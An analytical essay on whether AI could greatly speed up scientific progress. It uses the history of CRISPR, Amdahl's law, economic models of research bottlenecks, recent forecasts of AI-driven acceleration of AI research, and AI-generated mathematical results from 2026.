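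The geneticist Eric Lander gives the most detailed account in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). He directed the Broad Institute, which was then in a patent dispute over CRISPR, and Vence reports in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that the article did not disclose this. This is a reason to doubt how he assigns credit, but less reason to doubt his dates for when papers appeared.

The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and reported them in 1993. Over the next decade, researchers suggested that the repeats helped to regulate genes, repair DNA or divide it between daughter cells. These guesses were all wrong, but researchers had little evidence to judge them by.

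In August 2003 Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with the public DNA databases. He had tried this before and found nothing, but the databases had grown. This time 88 spacers matched, and about two-thirds of the matches were to viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can spread between bacteria. From these matches he realised that CRISPR was an immune system.

Even in 2003, only about one spacer in fifty matched any known sequence. With a tenth as much DNA to search, Mojica might have found six matches to viruses and plasmids instead of about sixty, and with a hundredth he might well have found none. *The CRISPR tool kit for genome editing and beyond* notes that many of the virus genomes became available because laboratories sequenced other organisms during the Human Genome Project.

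Two French groups independently reached much the same conclusion, and all three published in 2005. By late 2004 Philippe Horvath, who worked for a maker of bacterial cultures for food, had also noticed that bacteria with certain spacers resisted certain viruses. Because several people succeeded so close together, they probably all needed the larger databases, much as Edison and Swan both needed better pumps.

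A bolder scientist might have guessed in the early 1990s that CRISPR gives bacteria immunity to viruses, but a test would probably have failed and made a correct idea look wrong. The scientist could have exposed bacteria to a virus and then read the survivors' spacers. Horvath and his colleagues did roughly this in the 2007 experiment that proved CRISPR gives immunity. They used bacteria that ferment milk, and found that the resistant survivors had added pieces of the virus's DNA to their own. But the obvious species to try in the early 1990s was *E. coli*, whose standard laboratory strain normally keeps its CRISPR system switched off.

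### From immune system to editing tool

Somebody thought of editing genes with CRISPR in less than 25 years. In 2008, a year after the proof of immunity, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that CRISPR acts on DNA and suggested that it could work as a programmable cutting tool outside bacteria. They applied for a patent but later abandoned the application, which did not include enough experimental evidence.

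Biologists already wanted such a tool. They had known since the mid-1990s that cutting DNA at a chosen point makes it much easier to edit there. Their existing cutters worked, but required a new protein for each new target.

In *CRISPR RNA maturation by trans-encoded small RNA and host factor RNase III*, Deltcheva, Chylinski and colleagues (2011) identified a part of CRISPR that was still unknown, a second RNA called tracrRNA. They found it by sequencing the RNA in a disease-causing bacterium. TracrRNA pairs with the repeats in one long RNA and helps to turn it into short guides. When the team deleted the gene for tracrRNA, the bacteria could no longer make the guides or defend themselves. Later work showed that the cutting protein, Cas9, also needs tracrRNA to cut.

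Better thinking might have found tracrRNA sooner. It contains a 25-letter stretch that matches the repeats except at one letter, so anyone who suspected that the molecule existed could have searched the genome for it. Deltcheva and colleagues found likely equivalents in other bacteria this way. But they had a known example to follow, and an earlier researcher would still have had to delete the gene to show that it mattered. The experiments also took time after the team had found the molecule. According to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*, the team had mapped the bacterium's small RNAs by 2008, but the paper came out only in March 2011.

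In June 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues reported that Cas9 could cut DNA in a test tube at a place they chose. They also joined the two RNAs into a single guide. *Functional genetics for all* describes this as a straightforward way to make customised cutting enzymes. The Lithuanian biochemist Virginijus Siksnys had submitted similar results on programmable cutting two months earlier, but the journal *Cell* rejected them within six days.

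The table divides up the 25 years. The last column is a judgement about each period.

| Period | What was missing | Could better thinking have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2003 | Enough sequenced DNA to identify the spacers | Slightly |
| 2003–2005 | A journal willing to publish the answer | Yes, if editors had judged better |
| 2005–2007 | An experiment to prove immunity | Slightly |
| 2007–2008 | The proposal to edit genes | Yes, but it took only a year |
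| 2008–2011 | The second RNA | Probably by a year or two |
| 2011–2012 | A test of the parts outside the cell | Slightly |

By this estimate, better ideas would have saved perhaps two to four years, and better journal editors another year and a half. Researchers spent nearly all the remaining time collecting data and doing experiments. CRISPR editing became feasible around 2011, or in 2008 if a team could have made it work without identifying every part, so it was at most about four years late.

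Amodei's point about connections is better supported. *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas* describes the editing tool as the result of two separate research programmes meeting. Feng Zhang, a bioengineer in Boston who was looking for an easier way to target genes, first heard of CRISPR at a talk in February 2011, more than two years after Marraffini and Sontheimer had published their suggestion. With an AI system that read papers from both fields, he could have learned of it in 2008. As with the maser, the advance required knowledge of both subjects rather than greater intelligence.

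More researchers would have helped too. *On the Origin of CRISPR Cas* (2019) reports that only specialists were interested in CRISPR for more than 20 years. A larger field could have sequenced viruses on purpose instead of waiting for their sequences to appear in the databases, but it would also have needed money and sequencing machines.

Experiments were still necessary after 2012. Zhang saw a weak effect in human cells in April 2011 but spent another year improving it. His first Cas9 clumped together in one part of the nucleus, so he switched to a version from another bacterium. The short single guide that worked in the test tube performed poorly in living cells. *RNA-programmed genome editing in human cells* (Jinek, East and colleagues, 2013) also reported that a longer guide worked better. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted these problems without experiments.

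### Talented people or good laboratories?

Some people make more than one major discovery. Before he worked on CRISPR, Zhang worked with Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden at Stanford to develop optogenetics, a way to switch on brain cells with light. Deisseroth's laboratory later developed CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's developed expansion microscopy, which swells tissue to make small structures easier to see. Amodei names all of these among the important advances.

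This is very unlikely to be luck. Suppose that 10,000 heads of laboratories were equally likely to make each of 30 major discoveries. There are 435 pairs of discoveries, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to the same person, so the chance that anybody makes two or more is only about 4 per cent.

The calculation does not show that talent explains the difference, though. The three men had worked together at a rich university, and each later ran a well-equipped laboratory. Early success brings money and able students, which make further success more likely. The three may also have learned from one another how to choose problems, in which case other people could learn part of their skill.

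CRISPR itself fits the premise less well. *Perspectives of RNAi, CUADb and CRISPR/Cas as Innovative Antisense Technologies* says the discovery is difficult to attribute to any one person or team because so many groups contributed. Lander's account includes about a dozen main scientists in nine countries. Few of them had a large part in any other discovery on Amodei's list.

CRISPR is a better example of a project that began small. Mojica's university gave him hardly any money to start a laboratory, so he studied the repeats on a computer and pasted spacers into a search program one at a time. His work was cheap because other people had already spent a great deal sequencing the DNA in the databases he searched, much of it with government money.

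We also can't learn much about how well small projects do by counting only successes. If 90 per cent of projects are small, they will produce most of the discoveries even if each large project is eight times as likely to succeed. Amodei would need figures on failures as well, or on discoveries per dollar.

### Good ideas that nobody backed

The delay to mRNA vaccines had less to do with a missing idea. These vaccines contain RNA instructions that the body's cells follow to make a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Katalin Karikó began working on mRNA treatments at the University of Pennsylvania around 1990. She repeatedly failed to win grants, and the university demoted her in 1995. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman reported that altering one of the RNA's building blocks greatly reduced the inflammation the RNA caused.

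With more support, Karikó might have succeeded several years sooner. Funders considered her idea but chose others, which was a failure of selection. Lack of support caused only part of the delay, because researchers also had to develop tiny fatty particles that could carry the RNA safely into cells.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, gives a similar explanation for penicillin, attributing a ten-year delay largely to scepticism and disagreement about its chemistry and medical value. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection. Mojica's work on CRISPR also met resistance. Four journals rejected his paper on the immune system before a fifth accepted it, and one of the French groups also had four rejections.

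Smarter reviewers would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but perhaps not many fewer, because the evidence they need often does not exist yet. Korzekwa finds that experts usually disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. For example, few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to succeed. Korzekwa did not check this pattern rigorously, and he estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong.

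Having more good ideas could even make selection harder. If a funder can pay for one good proposal in five, and AI helps scientists write ten times as many, the same budget will pay for only one in fifty. Extra intelligence would then help mainly by making each idea cheaper to test, or by finding fatal flaws in proposals before anyone funds them.

### Could hundreds of discoveries happen at once?

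CRISPR, optogenetics and cell therapies for cancer came from largely separate lines of work, so Amodei is probably right that biologists can pursue many discoveries at once. But these discoveries are less independent than they look, because they rely on the same tools. For example, the CRISPR researchers needed genome sequencing, which is also on Amodei's list, first to identify the spacers and then, in a newer and faster form, to find tracrRNA.

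Working in parallel also produces more discoveries without making any one of them quicker. Eight years passed between the first papers on CRISPR's immune role and the first use of CRISPR to edit human cells. If a hundred projects started together and each took about that long, most of the results would arrive near the end of Amodei's five to ten years, and doctors would still have to test any treatments.

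His claim that about one discovery a year drives more than half of all progress is hard to check, because he gives no count. The share depends on how one divides credit between the first working version and later improvements, and by his own account CRISPR needed constant refinement to make it safe for use in people. The general idea is plausible, since thousands of laboratories now use CRISPR, but the 50 per cent figure is only an impression.

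### Modern brains and slow progress

History also seems to support the opposite conclusion, that intelligence does little by itself. People have probably had much the same brains for at least 50,000 years, yet they began farming only about 12,000 years ago and had no wheel until about 5,500 years ago. If intelligence were enough, they should have made these advances much sooner.

The usual reply is that there were very few of them, as Katja Grace also suggests. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has some small chance of finding an improvement, and everybody else can then use it, so

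growth rate of technology = g × population

where g is the average person's contribution. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. The larger population then improved technology faster, which allowed it to grow faster still.

About four million people were alive at the end of the last ice age, compared with about eight billion today. In the model, an improvement that takes eight billion people one year would take four million people two thousand years. The model exaggerates the difference, because technology has not sped up in line with population in recent decades. But even a much weaker effect would have made prehistoric progress very slow.

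Kremer also used something close to a natural experiment. Melting ice raised sea levels and separated several populations for roughly ten thousand years. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the model, but these are only a few cases, and large regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

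In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich adds that people rely on knowledge that no individual could work out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Burke and Wills learned to eat a local fern called nardoo, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha had methods that made nardoo safe to eat, but the explorers did not prepare it properly, and they starved.

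Henrich thinks small groups can even lose knowledge. Most people who copy a difficult skill do it slightly worse than their teacher, and a few do it better. A large group has enough learners that somebody surpasses the teacher in each generation, but a small one may not. He uses this to explain why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools thousands of years after the sea cut them off. Some archaeologists think instead that the Tasmanians may have had less need for the tools.

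These replies refute the argument that slow progress shows intelligence to be of little use. People's brains changed little while their rate of progress changed enormously, so something else must explain the change. But this also means that the historical record has no clear case in which g doubled, so it cannot show what would happen if intelligence increased.

The model is encouraging in one respect, since millions of AI copies would greatly increase the number of minds. They would also start with much of humanity's written knowledge, unlike Burke and Wills in the desert. But they would have less of the practical knowledge that people seldom write down, and copies that think alike would add less than the same number of different people.

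### Is talent the limit?

Amodei's strongest premises are that new tools matter a great deal, that repeated success is not just luck, and that biologists can work on many discoveries at once. His claim that hundreds of discoveries are already within reach depends most on the premise that discoveries could have come years earlier, which is his weakest premise in the case of CRISPR. Other tools on his list may have arrived longer after they became possible, but checking this would require dating each tool's prerequisites, as was done for CRISPR.

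A tenfold increase is still possible, but perhaps for a different reason. The AI Amodei describes runs experiments as well as thinking about them. Thousands of tireless biologists in the 1990s could have sequenced many more viruses and tested every guess about the repeats, even if none was cleverer than Mojica. But they would have needed laboratories, machines and money, and Amodei's argument from late discoveries does not show that these would have become ten times as plentiful.

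## How much faster does progress go if only the thinking speeds up?

If thinking takes less than half the time progress needs, speeding up thinking alone cannot double the pace, however fast it becomes. Larger speed-ups depend on whether AI can also shorten experiments, manufacturing and adoption, and current forecasts differ mostly on whether it can.

### The basic limit

Suppose a project takes T years and thinking takes a share s of them. AI then makes the thinking k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before:

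new time = (1 − s) × T + (s × T) ÷ k

Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

As k grows, s ÷ k shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − s). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program when some of its steps must run in order. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to AI that writes designs for computer chips. If writing the design takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.25.

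| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If only thinking got faster, the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology would require thinking to make up at least 90 per cent of the time research now takes. He doesn't assume that only thinking gets faster, because the AI he imagines also runs experiments.

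Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but people can also run more projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint. That law applies when people use extra capacity to tackle more problems in the same time.

### Ten inventions in a row

Many inventions can't be developed at the same time, because each supplies a part that the next one needs. In an example with made-up numbers, ten inventions form a chain, and each takes 20 years: 8 to find the idea, 7 to build and test it, and 5 for it to spread far enough to supply the next inventor. Countries have usually taken decades to adopt a major technology, but the spread takes only five years here because the next inventor needs only a supplier.

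| | Finding the idea | Building and testing | Spreading | All ten inventions | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At today's speed | 8 years | 7 years | 5 years | 200 years | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 1 month | 7 years | 5 years | 121 years | 1.7 |
| Better planning also halves the other stages | 1 month | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 61 years | 3.3 |

The speed-up depends much more on the assumption that finding the idea takes 8 of the 20 years than on the assumption that thinking is 100 times faster. If thinking were only ten times faster, the speed-up would still be about 1.6. If finding the idea took 16 years and thinking were 100 times faster, it would be 4.8.

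The example also assumes that the stages never overlap. If inventors could look for the next idea while the last invention was still spreading, each step would take 15 years at today's speed and 12 with fast thinking. The speed-up would then be only a factor of 1.25, because much of the thinking would already happen while people were waiting for something else.

A single overlooked idea would instead make the speed-up larger. If one of the ten inventions had to wait 600 years for its idea, as the flying shuttle probably did, the whole chain would take 792 years at today's speed and about 127 with fast thinking, a more than sixfold speed-up. Rare long waits can therefore matter more than typical ones, provided that somebody applies the fast thinking to the neglected problem.

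To get through the original chain ten times as fast, people would have to finish each step in two years. Even if ideas came almost instantly, they would need to build, test and spread each invention about six times as fast.

### Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones replaces the single share of time with three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to get the fastest progress. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

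The rate of progress depends on an average of the output r of every task:

average output = (mean of r^θ)^(1/θ), where θ is less than zero

The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest. If θ = −1, the average is the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and the output of one becomes infinite, their harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2.

When machines become infinitely good at the tasks they do, Jones's equations reduce to

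largest speed-up = (1 ÷ u)^(1 + 1/|θ|)

Here u is the share of today's research spending that goes on tasks the improved machines don't do. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for labour. So if machines became infinitely good at everything they do now, u would be two-thirds, and with θ = −1 research would go 1.5² = 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5. Laboratories gain the other factor of 1.5 by spending the money they save on the tasks that are still slow.

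The table shows how much the results depend on θ.

| What infinitely good machines do | Weak bottlenecks (θ = −½) | Medium (θ = −1) | Strong (θ = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Everything machines do now | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus 25% of what people do | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus 50% of what people do | 27 | 9 | 4.3 |
| The same, plus 90% of what people do | 3,375 | 225 | 37 |

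Jones concludes that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With θ = −1, research can't go ten times as fast until AI takes over about half the tasks people now do. If it takes over 60 per cent, machines also have to become about 100 times more productive to reach that speed, but if it takes over 80 per cent, ten times is enough.

The last three rows are probably too optimistic for laboratory science, because they assume that microscopes, buildings and chemicals become infinitely productive too. If half of today's spending on such things became no more productive, automating 90 per cent of human tasks would speed up research about 18 times instead of 225 times (with θ = −1).

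The evidence on θ is reasonable but indirect. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But they estimated it from differences between the people in research teams, and machines might combine with people differently.

Jones also notes that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. This is weaker evidence, because we would see the same thing if such calculations had always been a small part of the work.

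He expects the speedup to vary by field. A very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where thinking is nearly all of the work. He thinks the gain may be modest in drug development or particle physics, because experiments take up much of the work. Overall economic growth is further limited because it depends heavily on the industries that improve most slowly.

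Even a modest increase in growth could have a large effect in the long run. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the current rate.

### Why a million researchers can't all help at once

AI could also add to the number of researchers, but this only helps if they can find separate things to do. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell points out that duplicating a research paper adds nothing, unlike duplicating a factory, which doubles the output of goods. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

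Economists' standard models allow for some duplicated work among researchers, but they still assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell thinks this can't be right for very large numbers. Today's engineers, using today's tools, could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them worked on it, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them, and probably repeat this several times.

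AI research has the same difficulty, even though it happens on computers. Some of the calculations in training a model need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating work.

Trammell therefore proposes that

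useful research effort = the smaller of (researchers and equipment) and (the ability to use them at the same time)

He thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment was usually the tighter limit in the past, but that could change if AI makes researchers very plentiful. The pace of progress would then depend on how quickly people or AI systems improve the tools for dividing and combining research. If those tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, progress can accelerate as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, and if they improve slowly enough, research becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

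AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off gain, but its size is uncertain because hardly anyone has measured it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

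### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Progress may also take more and more thinking to continue at the same rate. EIG describes the best-known evidence, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace takes 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. Bloom's team found similar trends in other industries.

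If research gets harder as chips improve, a one-off increase in thinking would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose the work became 18 times harder over 45 years, or about 6.6 per cent harder with each year's worth of progress. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten and effort then stayed level, chips would at first improve ten times as fast. After about 14 years, the added difficulty would have slowed progress to its original rate. By then, chips would have advanced by about 36 years' worth of normal progress, compared with 140 if the tenfold speed-up had lasted.

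Teresa Fort and four colleagues have challenged this using more than forty years of company records. They found that companies get at least as many ideas from each dollar of research as they used to. They also found that the amount each idea adds to a company's growth has been fairly stable, which suggests that companies aren't simply patenting smaller ideas. They attribute slow growth to something that holds back all companies alike. On this view, AI would not run short of good ideas so quickly, but the extra ideas might do less for the economy than Bloom's results suggest.

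Rising difficulty also slows progress less if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty does. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* shows this with a simplified version of a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Each step up in technology is twice as hard as the one before, but it also lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, so each step takes a fifth as long as the last. If one step takes a century, the next takes 20 years, then four, then less than one.

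This works only if robots can do every task. Otherwise, they have to wait for people to finish the rest. In another version of the example, computers take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the population grows by 0.7 per cent. The number of people available for each remaining task then grows by about 3 per cent a year. It doubles every 23 years, which is how long each step takes. Without automation, each step would take a century. Automation makes progress more than four times as fast, but progress never accelerates, even after 99 per cent of the tasks are automated.

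That conclusion depends on every task being essential. As Clancy notes, if researchers could make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and much more analysis, an AI that could only analyse data would speed up progress nearly as much as one that could do everything.

### Why the other stages need not stay fixed

New tools have already shortened many slow stages. Reading the DNA that contains the CRISPR repeats used to take months and now takes a day. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in 1901 and used it to test about two hundred model wings in a couple of months, far quicker than building a glider for each shape. Somebody had to invent these tools, so better thinking shortened the work in both cases.

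Simulation can have a similar effect. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 materials and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the instruments have time to measure only two. The simulations save a great deal of work, since nobody could have tested all 10,000 by hand, but progress still depends on how many measurements the instruments can make.

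Simulations are also reliable only where somebody has checked them against measurements. A simulation of a well-understood metal might replace most experiments, while one of a human liver would probably miss some drug side effects because biologists don't know everything that happens there. Robot laboratories that choose and run their own experiments could supply more measurements. DeBardeleben expects them to work best with standard samples and instruments, and to help less with fieldwork or large, unique facilities.

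He also considers, and partly accepts, the objection that AI should make it easier to choose between ideas and check results, since both involve reasoning. But reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, or the authority to approve a risky experiment.

Some studies are slow because of what they measure. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. A clever researcher might find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, and later trials could then finish much sooner. But someone would first have to show that the sign was reliable, either by following patients for long enough or by finding old blood samples from patients whose fate is known.

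Savings like these can build on one another. Suppose that in the chain of ten inventions, thinking is 100 times faster and each new invention also makes all later building, testing and spreading a fifth shorter. The chain then takes about 54 years, a speed-up of 3.7, which is only slightly better than halving those stages once. But the tenth invention takes less than two years instead of today's 20, so by the end progress is about 12 times as fast as today. The case for very large speed-ups therefore depends on whether AI can keep improving the tools, and it would look weak for the first few decades even if it were correct.

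Manufacturing might speed up too. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a design by Damon Binder for a simple solar power system that plentiful robot workers could build. Binder estimates that such a system could double in size within weeks. This is only a calculation and assumes that the robots already exist, but it suggests that physical growth could be faster than it has been with human workers.

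### What the forecasts assume

The most direct measurement of a speed-up so far comes from AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

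Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, used these results in a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if nothing else changed, the tasks that AI sped up must originally have taken at least 41 per cent of the time. If they took half of it, AI must have made them nearly six times as fast.

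Lifland and colleagues now think that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of their methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 even though they only extend recent trends and don't assume that AI will speed up research further. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

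These forecasts are about AI research, which has few of the slow stages that hold back medicine. Its experiments run on computers, and a new model can help build its successor as soon as it works. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Trammell's limits and a shortage of chips would still constrain progress eventually.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that skill at well-defined tasks carries over to open-ended research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they report that in their own tests, leading AI agents produced research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Such results can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

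Their main argument would hold even if AI became excellent at research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and limit how fast that happens. They disagree with critics who treat clinical trials as a fixed obstacle, and ask whether computer simulations and new rules could make testing faster. They don't say how much faster, so their view is hard to compare with a numerical estimate such as Amodei's.

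| | Prediction | What it assumes about the stages other than thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | AI speeds up most experiments, or runs many more of them at once |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Computer experiments and the supply of chips don't hold AI research back much |
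| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, on a simple extrapolation | The gains in AI research continue to compound |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Rapid progress in AI, with slower changes in society | Organisations and rules change slowly, though reform could speed them up |

The predictions contradict one another less than they seem to. Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 even if patients then wait years for a drug that AI designed that year, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. The limits in this section matter most for Amodei's forecast, because it requires a tenfold speed-up in a field where much of the work is experimental. In Jones's model with θ = −1, that would require AI to take over at least 68 per cent of biological research, measured by today's spending, and to be almost infinitely good at it. This seems possible if AI can run laboratories and replace many animal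 tests, but very unlikely if it can only read, reason and advise.

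## What has AI done with problems that were waiting for an idea?

In 2026 AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, often with only a few hours of computing for each. Meanwhile, a drug that AI had helped design was only starting its last major trial. This is roughly what we would expect if mathematics had been short of ideas and medicine mostly short of experiments. The comparison is a useful test because thinking suddenly became more readily available, while laboratories and hospitals changed little.

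### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common jobs computers do. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes n³ multiplications, or eight when n is 2. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly tried to prove that eight was the minimum, but found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). His method also works on large matrices if each is split into four blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as about n^2.81.

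The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps in any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Between 1987 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known value only from about 2.376 to 2.371. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that these small gains had been "extremely difficult to obtain".

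On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released another, which proved that the exponent can't be lower. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the second result also sets a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for matrices of every size. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that minimum is about 2.8 million, while the textbook method takes a billion multiplications.

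The first proof starts with polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, rewrites it in mostly elementary steps. Suppose we want to multiply a short polynomial A by eleven others, P₁ to P₁₁. Instead of doing eleven multiplications, we can multiply A by ten differences, P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. If we then shift the results and add them up, nearly everything cancels:

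A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + … + z⁹A(P₁₀ − zP₁₁) = AP₁ − z¹⁰AP₁₁

The two remaining products don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and use it to work out the others one by one. We now have eleven products from ten multiplications. That saves nothing yet, because each difference is one term longer than the polynomials we started with. But the two remaining products have a gap between them, and the AI's construction fits part of a twelfth product into it without making anything longer.

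Repeating this in many variables builds up the saving. If each step uses c multiplications instead of ten, the exponent can come as close as we like to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

This is 2.367 when c is 10, which already beats the record from before September 2026. It is 2.261 when c is 100, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows. Pass calls the resulting algorithm "galactic", because it would save work only on matrices far too large for any computer.

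Most of the tools were old. OpenAI's proof used a theory that Strassen had published by 1988. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, using a variant of an idea from 1990 and part of one from 1981. By the standard used for late inventions, proving the upper limit of 9/4 had therefore been feasible for about 35 years. Other researchers published their own proofs within weeks, including one in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026). They could evidently understand the idea quickly once they had it, so the hard part had been finding it.

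The November result was probably not late, because its proof relies on other results that did not exist until then, and AI supplied those too. The proof is by contradiction. A method that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, but other papers that OpenAI released the same day prove that these networks can't shrink below a certain size.

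### Long walks between corners

In 1957 the mathematician Warren Hirsch asked how many edges one might need to follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another by the shortest route. He suggested that the answer is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and three edges are enough to get between any two corners. The question also applies to shapes with thousands of dimensions, called polytopes.

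It matters because of the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Each constraint is a side of a polytope, and the method moves from corner to corner towards the best one. If even the shortest route between two corners can be extremely long, the method can't always be fast.

Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's original suggestion in 2010 with a shape that needed about 5 per cent more steps than it allowed. Mathematicians then turned to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of sides and dimensions. Some experts believed it, some did not, and most would not have bet either way.

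OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof on 24 November 2026, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The disproof describes polytopes whose longest walks grow faster than any fixed power. According to a chatbot that Huiberts asked, the smallest of these shapes has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could have found one by trying examples. The practical effect is small because real simplex programs slightly alter the constraints as they run, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a method of this kind is fast.

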